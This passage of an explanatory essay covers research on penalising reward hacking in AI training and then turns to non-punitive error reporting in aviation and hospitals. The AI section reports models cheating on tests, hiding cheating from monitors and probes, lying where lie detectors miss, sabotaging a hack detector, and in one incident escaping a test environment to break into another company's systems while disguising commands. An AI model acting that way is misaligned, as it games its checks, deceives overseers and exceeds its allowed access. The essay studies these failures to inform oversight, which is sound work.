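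These rewards were stranger than most real ones, because only the wrong behaviour earned them. Even so, the result means that silent cheating alone does not show that a penalty caused the silence, so Google's comparison run is the most informative part of its account. Yan and Hewitt also found a partial remedy. When they told the model in its instructions what the training really rewarded, its reasoning mentioned this far more often, and their two scores for how well a monitor could do rose by 24 and 42 percentage points.

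### Penalties that reduced the cheating itself

Several experiments found that penalties removed most of the cheating, and some of these also checked with tests that the model could not see.

In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models that had been told how to cheat and then learned to do it in real coding environments used to train Claude. Learning to cheat led the models into other kinds of misconduct. In the main experiment, when researchers asked the model to write a program for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the program in 12% of trials. Penalising the hacks that an automatic classifier detected during training prevented both the hacking and the wider misconduct.

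Hochberg notes that these hacks were blatant and easy to detect. A penalty should work against such hacks, because the model rarely gets a reward for cheating before honest solutions take over.

MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried ordinary safety training, which rewards good behaviour in conversations. The models then behaved well in chat-like tests but were still misaligned when working alone on longer tasks. A developer who tested them only in conversation would have overestimated the improvement, like a therapist who saw the self-injuring children only in the treatment room.

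Jiang and colleagues made cheating more tempting. They told the model Qwen3-8B that its only goal was to print "ALL PASS", by any means, and let it edit the tests. With neutral instructions and tests it couldn't edit, the model took shortcuts in only 0.9% of 4,000 attempts. The researchers' monitor reads the numbers that the model computes internally while it writes code. They hid 12 tests for each problem from the model, and a separate model judged whether each attempt was a shortcut. In an audit of 305 attempts, human reviewers working with a language model agreed with the final labels 97% of the time.

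A strong penalty reduced the share of cheats among solutions that passed the visible tests from 82–91% to 1–5%. The model still produced honest, correct solutions, and the monitor remained accurate as the model changed. Jiang and colleagues had trained the monitor to recognise attempts at cheating whether or not they succeeded.

The largest set of results comes from *The Obfuscation Atlas*, a 2026 study by Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues. They rewarded models for passing one visible coding test and kept further tests hidden. They also penalised answers that a probe, a simple detector that works from the model's internal activity, flagged as deceptive. Hochberg reanalysed the published results by comparing how often each model's solutions passed the visible test with how often they passed all the tests. If 90% pass the visible test and 50% pass them all, the gap is 40 percentage points.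 The next table shows how many training runs ended with a gap of more than 30 points.

| Size of penalty | Training runs | Runs with a large gap | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 21 | 72% |
| 1 | 86 | 46 | 53% |
| 3 | 90 | 31 | 34% |
| 10 | 90 | 13 | 14% |

Large gaps became much rarer as the penalty grew. If the penalty had simply taught the model to conceal its cheating, they should have become more common. The hidden tests carried no reward, so the model had no incentive to pass them just to appear compliant. However, a small gap isn't always a good result, because a program that fails every test has no gap. The penalty applied from the start of training, so these runs don't show what happens when a developer adds one after a model has learned to cheat.

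In the same data, heavier penalties went with better behaviour on average, but a low deception score from the probe was little help in judging whether a particular model could be trusted. Of the 266 runs with a penalty, 119 ended with a very low score, and 75 of those still had a gap of more than 10 points. Hochberg then added a second check, applying the same probe to an unchanged copy of the original model as it processed the answers. That removed 52 of the 119 runs, but 33 of the remaining 67 still had gaps above 10 points.

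Part of this is due to where Hochberg set the cut-off. For two of the three datasets used to build the probes, it was so low that it rejected some of the best-behaved runs.

Baldo and colleagues found real improvement in work that no automatic test can score. They trained one model to act as a counsellor and another to write short stories, using a reward model, which is a program that predicts which answers people will prefer. When trained on that reward alone, the models developed habits that the reward model scored highly. About 60% of the counsellor's replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic".

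In a second version of the training, another language model looked for new habits of this kind every five rounds and added penalties for them. Unlike a fixed list, these penalties changed as the model's behaviour did. The results scored slightly lower with the reward model but higher on outside benchmarks. Late in training, the penalised counsellor averaged 3.84 on a benchmark of mental health conversations, compared with 3.39 without the penalties. For the stories, the averages were 60.8 with the penalties and 56.0 without them.

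### Why catching most lies may not be enough

The accuracy of the monitor explains some of the difference between these results. Cundy and Gleave (2025) varied it directly in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. They built a set of about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one question, a finance chief asks an app's assistant whether anything unusual has happened lately. The truthful answer is that the app recommended unsuitable content to children, and the deceptive answer is that there was no incident.

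The experiment imitates a company that relies on cheap reviewers, who prefer a flattering lie when they don't notice it. A lie detector flags suspicious answers for more careful review. A truthful answer is worth 1 point, an undetected lie 2 and a detected lie −1. If the detector catches a share *t* of lies, the average value of a lie is:

2(1 − *t*) − *t* = 2 − 3*t*

A typical lie is worth more than 1 only if the detector catches fewer than a third of lies. At 70% detection, it is worth −0.1, so honesty should earn a clearly higher reward.

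When the detector caught less than about 70 to 75% of the lies in the original data, models that learned by trial and error gave deceptive answers to more than 85% of questions. A calculation that treats the chance of detection as fixed fails here, because training moved the models towards the particular lies that the detector missed, which each earned the full 2 points. The Chilean fish sellers also faced a falling risk of detection as they gained experience.

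More accurate detectors produced more honest models. In one comparison, a model trained with a detector that caught 95% of lies lied in 8% of its answers, while a model trained with one that caught 57% lied in 93%. Cundy and Gleave used a separate model to check answers against the facts in the question, so these rates include lies the detectors missed. The separate model agreed with human reviewers 91% of the time.

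Cundy and Gleave's explanation makes the success less reassuring. The models learned from a reward model trained on the reviewers' choices, not directly from the values 2, 1 and −1. With a good detector, undetected lies were so rare in those choices that the reward model apparently never learned to give them a higher reward. The incentive to deceive remained. When Cundy and Gleave used a more powerful reward model with access to the true values, it generally led to more deception with the same detector. More capable systems may therefore need better detectors, although they also found that detectors tend to improve as models get larger.

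Two other training choices affected how often models lied. Some models learned from a fixed collection of answers instead of trying out their own, so they had little chance to discover which lies went unnoticed. They lied in fewer than 25% of answers when the detector's accuracy was realistic. Developers can also penalise a model for moving far from its original behaviour, a method called regularisation. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought deception close to zero, while a very weak one left about 90% of answers both deceptive and undetected. Staying close to the original models helped because they were already fairly honest.

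In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, too, all 33 runs that passed both probe checks despite gaps above 10 points had only light regularisation. But regularisation doesn't always help. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, compared two runs in which a model learned to hack. The model's reasoning matched its actions in the run without regularisation but not in the run with it. Two runs are very little evidence, but regularisation keeps a model close to its original version, which could plausibly preserve innocent-sounding reasoning as well as honest conduct.

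Cundy and Gleave used one set of questions, simulated reviewers, and tested models with at most 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The lie-detector accuracy at which models shift from honesty to evasion would probably differ in other settings.

### How far the comparison with people holds

As with the nurses and the fish sellers, behaviour that escapes the penalty is still rewarded and becomes more common. Hochberg compares this to natural selection, because a model's behaviours vary, earn different rewards and persist when the rewards are high. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring these selection pressures, and the paper's tests on real training runs support the framework.

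Selection of this kind can work on things that have no mind and no fear of punishment. Hochberg describes an experiment by the biologist and computer scientist Charles Ofria on digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves. Ofria tested each new organism separately and deleted any that copied itself faster than its parent. The population evolved to detect the test and copy themselves more slowly during it.

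The children who lied about the toy were probably frightened, and the nurses resented the time stamps, but the model experiments can be explained without either feeling, whether or not language models have anything like them. The model doesn't even need to have any information about the penalty. A threat changes a child's behaviour only if the child hears it, but the penalty in Google's run was an accident and still changed what the model wrote.

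Training acts on a model more directly than a fine acts on a clerk. The clerk hears about the fine and decides how to respond, whereas training changes the weights that produce the model's behaviour. Training is also less haphazard than evolution, where mutations arise whether or not they help. Each update adjusts the model to raise its expected reward, so a penalty can create new behaviour that the monitor misses as well as preserve such behaviour where it already exists.

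All of a model's behaviour depends on the same weights, so changing one behaviour can change another. In MacDiarmid's experiment, both the cheating and the benefit of penalising it spread this way. In Baldo's story-writing model, habits that the reward encouraged in the stories also appeared in the reasoning, which the reward model never scored. Leaving the reasoning out of the reward therefore removes the most direct pressure on it, but not all pressure.

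### What developers do with a flagged attempt

OpenAI has decided not to use its misalignment monitors to penalise models, because penalties might teach models to get past the monitors. A flagged attempt keeps its reward and stays in the training, according to Hochberg's account of OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). OpenAI has also kept its policy against grading written reasoning, despite the accidents.

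Letting detected cheats keep their reward protects the monitors, but it means the developer is knowingly encouraging cheating. In the table of four attempts, such a cheat is reinforced as strongly as an honest solution. The policy makes sense only if something else removes the reward for cheating.

*Steering RL Training* compared penalties with dropping flagged attempts from training, which neither reinforces nor discourages them. But attempts that the monitor misses still earn their full reward, so dropping flagged attempts, like penalising them, favours whatever the monitor can't detect.

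The most direct alternative is to repair the task so that cheating is not rewarded. The insurance company did this by paying its clerks only after the customer had confirmed receiving the money. If a model passes by changing the tests, a developer can lock the test files, score the program on tests the model never sees, and remove problems that have no solution. These repairs work only for flaws the developer has found.

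An incident in July 2026 showed that unsolvable tasks can cause serious trouble. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills on 898 problems when the models escaped from the test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to look for the answers. The set included 198 problems that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the set but 93% of the problems the models discussed on a message board they had improvised. In about 7% of the transcripts that outside investigators examined, the models also disguised some of their commands, apparently because they wrongly expected the scorer to read the record. Hochberg cautions that the incident doesn't establish that earlier penalties had taught the models to disguise commands.

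OpenAI is now expanding its graders to judge how a model completed a task as well as whether it did. If the graders lower the score for misconduct they detect, they will impose the kind of penalty that OpenAI avoids with its monitors, and models could learn to hide misconduct instead of avoiding it. But the new graders also reward a model for correctly reporting that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely, which resembles paying the clerks for honest reports of impossible claims.

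*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that found the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. How much of this improvement is real depends on whether the testers could recognise cheating that the companies' own monitors would miss.

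## Pilots and hospital staff who can report errors without punishment

OpenAI's newer graders reward a model for admitting that a task is broken. For 50 years, aviation authorities have similarly let pilots who report honest mistakes escape the usual punishment. If penalties teach people to hide mistakes, reducing the penalty for those who report them should lead to more reports, but it might also make people less careful.

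The United States began letting pilots report errors without punishment after a crash in December 1974. The crew of a TWA airliner misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early on the way into Dulles Airport near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no way to warn pilots at other airlines.

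### How an American pilot reports a mistake

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes the rules for American pilots and punishes those who break them. It recognised that pilots would therefore not trust it to run a national reporting system, so it agreed to pay for one but asked NASA to run it, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976.

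FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the current rules. Suppose a pilot mishears an instruction and climbs above the assigned altitude:

1. The pilot sends NASA an account of what happened, online or by post. A strip on the form carries the pilot's name and contact details.
2. NASA checks whether the report describes a crime or an accident. If it does, NASA passes it to the authorities with the name attached.
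3. Otherwise NASA stamps the strip with the date and returns it to the pilot as a receipt, without keeping a copy. Until then, its staff can use the strip to contact the pilot with questions.
4. Analysts delete everything that could identify the pilot or anyone else in the report. NASA uses what remains for safety alerts, research, a newsletter and a public database.

The FAA can't use a pilot's report to NASA as evidence against the pilot. If it learns of the mistake from someone else, such as an air traffic controller, it can still record a violation. But it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence if the mistake was inadvertent and the pilot can prove that they sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they learned or should have learned of it. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or a lack of competence, or pilots the FAA has found in violation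 of its rules in the previous five years.

The report therefore works like free insurance against a suspension. If the FAA has a 20% chance of learning of the error another way, and a suspension would cost the pilot $10,000 in lost pay, the stamped strip is worth $2,000 on average. If nobody else could ever find out, the strip is worth nothing, and the pilot has only a professional reason to report, though still nothing to fear from it.

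NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total. In February 2026 it received 8,846, slightly more than half of them from airline and air-taxi pilots. *Reporting and preventing medical mishaps* (Barach and Small, 2000) put the number at just over 30,000 a year, about a quarter of the present rate. The FAA says NASA has never breached a reporter's confidentiality.

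### Why a discount need not weaken deterrence

In 1994 the economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed how the law could reward confession without encouraging violations. Suppose a company that secretly dumps waste has a 10% chance of a $100,000 fine, so it loses $10,000 on average. If the government offers a fine of $9,900 to companies that report themselves, the company does slightly better by confessing, but dumping costs it almost as much as before. The government also saves the expense of looking for companies that have already confessed.

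Robert Innes's 2001 proposal applies the same idea to offenders who can pay to avoid detection. If the company could spend $3,000 on hiding the waste and halve its chance of getting caught, hiding would cost it $8,000 on average, including fines, so the fine for confessing would have to be below $8,000. Dumping would then be cheaper than the government intended. But the government could raise the ordinary fine to $140,000, which would make hiding cost $10,000 on average, and charge slightly less than $10,000 to companies that confess. Even with the heavier ordinary fine, no company would hide its waste, because confessing would always be cheaper.

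Pilots who qualify for the FAA's waiver, however, face no penalty at all, rather than a slightly smaller one. A company that could report its own violations without being penalized would dump as much waste as it liked. The FAA avoids this problem by excluding deliberate violations. But pilots also choose how carefully to prepare, and those who prepare less will make more inadvertent mistakes, which the exclusion doesn't cover.

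The Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide by an international group of aviation specialists, quotes both sides of the argument over whether punishment deters negligence. The American Law Institute wrote in 1962 that the prospect of punishment gives people another reason to take care. Paul Robinson and Jane Grall replied in 1983 that negligent people are unaware of the risk they are taking, so the law arguably can't deter them. That conclusion seems doubtful, because someone who fears punishment may look for risks they would otherwise have missed.

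A better reply, at least for pilots, is that they already have a strong reason to avoid a crash because they are on the aircraft. This doesn't apply to air traffic controllers or surgeons. The American system also keeps some deterrence, because a pilot whose violation goes on record loses the protection for the next five years.

### Punishing recklessness but not honest error

Most safety specialists now reject a complete amnesty. In his foreword to the guide, the psychologist James Reason criticised the "no-blame" approach of the 1990s for failing to deal with people who knowingly, and often repeatedly, behave dangerously. The alternative is a "just culture", in which an organisation protects people who report honest mistakes but still punishes recklessness. Reason wrote that aviation organisations that had tried this found only about 10% of the actions that contributed to bad events culpable.

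The guide uses four categories of behaviour from David Marx, who writes about workplace discipline. The table applies them to an invented case of a nurse who gives a patient the wrong drug.

| Category | What the nurse did | Response in a just culture |
|---|---|---|
| Human error | Picked up the wrong one of two similar bottles | No punishment |
| Negligence | Missed a risk that a careful nurse would have noticed | No punishment, perhaps retraining |
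| Recklessness | Skipped a check to finish early, knowing that this could seriously harm the patient | Punishment |
| Intentional violation | Knew it was the wrong drug and gave it anyway | Punishment |

The hospital's response doesn't depend on whether the patient came to harm, because the nurse controls the decision but not its outcome. In difficult cases, investigators can ask whether an equally qualified and motivated colleague might have made the same mistake in the same circumstances. If so, the hospital would do better to store the two bottles on different shelves than to punish the nurse.

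Someone still has to decide which category an act belongs in, and a person considering whether to report can't be sure what the decision will be. Shackelford's *Proving Inadvertence to Support an ASRP Waiver of Sanction* describes an American pilot who lost the protection because a judge found the pilot's conduct neither deliberate nor inadvertent. When the guide appeared, Alaska Airlines promised not to discipline most employees who took part in an investigation of an error. But it made an exception for "a series of errors" that showed a general lack of care, defined a series as more than one, and let managers judge each case.

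A manager here could use discretion to punish someone for being honest, whereas supervisors in Udaipur used it to excuse nurses who had broken the rules. The danger is smaller in the American system because the FAA never sees who wrote the report, so a pilot who turns out not to qualify for protection is no worse off than one who kept quiet.

People might also try to pass off a deliberate violation as a mistake. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* states that the agency does not verify reports, so a false account would probably enter the database unchallenged. But it would not be enough to escape a penalty, because the FAA decides for itself whether the violation was deliberate.

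### Denmark's 2001 law

Danish pilots used to file safety reports without legal protection. In 1997 the country's freedom of information law forced the aviation authority to disclose their contents. The authority received half as many reports in 1998 as in 1996, according to *Learning from Incidents*, a presentation by one of its directors (Christensen, 2007). Air traffic controllers were also not reporting their mistakes because they feared punishment. After the chairman of their association described the problem on national television in 2000, a parliamentary committee asked the association to explain its case.

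Denmark's parliament unanimously changed the law, and the new rules took effect in August 2001. Pilots, air traffic controllers and aircraft mechanics must now report a wide range of safety problems or risk a fine. According to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024), those who report within 72 hours are immune from prosecution and discipline, unless the case involves an accident, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. Reports are confidential, and breaching that confidentiality is an offence. Employers can still retrain controllers or restrict their duties, as long as the purpose is safety.

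The law also makes it risky to rely on other people's silence. If a controller lets two aircraft get too close, the pilots have to report it too, and their reports can incriminate the controller unless the controller also files one.

The Global Aviation Information Network guide says that Danish air traffic control received 980 reports in the first year of reporting without punishment, compared with 15 the year before. The 15 were apparently all losses of separation, in which aircraft come closer together than the rules allow, while the 980 covered a much wider range of problems, so comparing the two totals greatly overstates the change in controllers' honesty. Reports of losses of separation roughly tripled, from 15 to between 40 and 50.

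The authority's own account, Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), broadly supports the later figure for controllers but gives no earlier one. It counts 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002, about 24% of them on air traffic control, or roughly 870. Reports of problems in flight, which the old system had also collected, rose by more than 75%.

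Immunity alone can't explain the improvement, because the law also introduced secrecy, a duty to report and a fine for not reporting, and managers briefed controllers on the changes. The fall in 1998 suggests that secrecy matters by itself, since the penalties for mistakes had apparently not changed.

A Dutch case suggests that prosecuting staff can discourage them from reporting errors. In 1998 a Delta Air Lines crew at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport abandoned their take-off in poor visibility when they saw a Boeing 747 ahead. In 2000 Dutch authorities prosecuted three controllers over the incident. According to FlightGlobal, air traffic control said staff were less willing to report incidents afterwards. The journalist Julian Moxon reported that Eurocontrol, the European air traffic agency, had warned that such prosecutions create a "don't get caught" culture.

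Unlike the Udaipur nurses' attendance, Danish reporting did not fade. By March 2007 the authority had received 20,722 reports, an average of about 3,700 a year, close to the total for 2002. In 2003 the European Union told its other members to set up similar systems. But the protection hasn't persuaded everyone to report. Bjørn and Grønlykke (2025) interviewed 13 European airline captains and found that they generally liked the idea of a just culture, but concluded that it had not yet reached its full potential for reporting.

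### What a rise in reports means

The number of reports depends on how many mistakes people make and what share of them they report:

reports = mistakes × share reported

Reports of losses of separation in Denmark could have tripled because controllers went from reporting 25% of these incidents to reporting 75%, or because they reported the same share but let aircraft get too close three times as often. The first explanation is far more likely, given how much the law changed the incentives, but both would produce the same count.

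A fall in reports is just as ambiguous. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) describes a programme through which employees of American charter airlines and similar companies report problems. Reports fell from 210 in January to 146 in June, and the regulatory violations among them fell from six to none. ACSF, the foundation that runs the programme, suggested that winter weather had raised the earlier figures, that safety had improved, or that fewer people were taking part.

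AIN's *ACSF ASAP Reports Dip Altitude Deviation Still Tops* (2025) suggested that the last explanation might be more likely, because NASA was still receiving about 11,000 reports a month. This is weak evidence, because the charter programme is so small by comparison that even a large change in its members' safety would hardly affect NASA's total.

The Danish authority had the same problem measuring its own success. In late 2002 it began a campaign against runway incursions, in which an aircraft enters a runway without permission. The number involving private pilots was 23 that year, then 52, 31, 18 and 9. Christensen presented this as a gradual improvement, but the figures seem to come from the reports themselves. The number may therefore have risen in 2003 because pilots were learning what to report, and later fallen because some of them were losing interest in reporting.

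An independent check of error reporting would be easy to design for air traffic control. A computer could search the radar recordings for every pair of aircraft that came too close, reported or not. Comparing its count with the controllers' reports each year would show how often they let aircraft get too close and how often they reported it. Danish investigators use radar recordings, but to reconstruct incidents that someone has already reported.

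Without such a check, the mix of reports offers a clue to whether people have become more open. Traficom's *Reporting culture*, from the Finnish transport regulator, says that most reports concern minor events when people report freely. A near-collision is hard to hide, so greater openness alone should increase reports of minor problems faster than reports of serious ones. The mix stops being a useful clue if managers demand reports. The Global Aviation Information Network guide warns against monthly quotas, which staff could easily fill with trivia.

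### Mistakes that hospitals never record

In a 1996 study of eight hospital nursing units, the organisational researcher Amy Edmondson expected the better-led units to have fewer drug errors, but they had more on record. A second researcher, who didn't know the error rates, visited the units and found that staff talked about mistakes more openly in those with more recorded errors. Edmondson concluded that good leaders had probably made staff more willing to reveal errors. The study doesn't establish that the better-led units were safer, because the sample was very small and nobody could count the errors that went unnoticed.

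Barach and Small cited estimates that 50 to 96% of the harm caused by medical care goes unreported. The inspector general of the US health department has since had physicians review the records of patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. HHS OIG (2022) found that a quarter of those in hospital in October 2018 were harmed by their care. The physicians judged that better care could have prevented 43% of the harm, which means much of the harm that hospitals fail to record isn't anybody's mistake.

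The inspector general then asked the hospitals whether their own systems had recorded these events. Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025) reports the answers for 266 events. The hospitals had missed 49% of them and had definitely recorded about 35%, while the other 16% were unclear. HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) had put the recorded share at 14%.

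HHS OIG's *Adverse Events* describes the new results as similar to those of a decade earlier, although the figures appear to show a large improvement. The two figures also measure different things, because the later study counted events that hospitals found through other surveillance as well as through incident reports.

Fear of punishment probably explains only part of the underreporting. In the 2012 study, staff did not think the event was something to report in 61% of all cases, or about seven in ten of those they missed. In the newer study, staff had not considered 46% of the missed events to be harm, according to Open Minds' *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half Of Patient Harm Events Among Medicare Beneficiaries*. Immunity would not get these events reported, although a clearer definition of harm might. However, the hospitals gave these explanations, and they have a reason to prefer innocent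 ones.

Barach and Small list fear of reprisals among the reasons for not reporting, along with extra work and doubts that reporting achieves anything. Fear of unfair treatment seems common. In recent NHS staff surveys in England, more than 80% of staff have said that their organisation encourages them to report errors, but only about 60% have said that it treats the people involved fairly.

The doubts about whether reporting achieves anything are also reasonable. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* found that hospitals investigated few of the events they recorded and made improvements after even fewer. According to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 recorded events to outside authorities, and they reported five.

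### Whether reporting prevents accidents

The evidence that protection increases reporting is much stronger than the evidence that reporting prevents accidents. NASA calls the number of accidents its system has prevented "unknowable". Barach and Small wrote only that people think reporting systems have contributed to low accident rates in dangerous industries.

It is easier to show that people acted on the reports than that the reports prevented crashes. NASA has issued more than 8,150 safety alerts, and its reports contributed to a 1981 rule that bans unnecessary conversation in the cockpit during critical parts of a flight. A warning about a confusing approach, like the one TWA's pilots never received, could clearly save lives, but nobody can count the crashes that such warnings may have prevented.

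American airliners crash far less often than they did in 1976, so protecting pilots evidently didn't make flying more dangerous overall. It is hard to tell how much the reporting system contributed to the decline, because aircraft, training and air traffic control have all improved. After the 1974 crash, the FAA also required airliners to carry equipment that warns crews when they are about to hit the ground, which would have reduced such crashes even without any reports. And because the reporting system opened to the whole country at once, there is no similar group of pilots without it to compare.

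Receiving many reports doesn't guarantee safety. AVweb's *Severe Runway Incursions Jump 44% in 2025* estimates that the most serious American runway incursions rose from nine to about 13 while NASA was receiving more reports than ever, though a difference of four could easily be chance. The article also quotes a government audit which found that the FAA "lacks an integrated approach" to analysing its data on these incidents.

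Hospitals would be a better place than airlines to test whether reporting prevents harm, because a quarter of the patients in the inspector general's review were harmed, while airline crashes are too rare for a trial to detect a change. Researchers could randomly choose some hospitals to introduce immunity for honest errors, and have physicians review patient records there and at other hospitals. The physicians would need evidence besides staff notes, since a nurse who is afraid to report an error may also leave it out of the patient's record.
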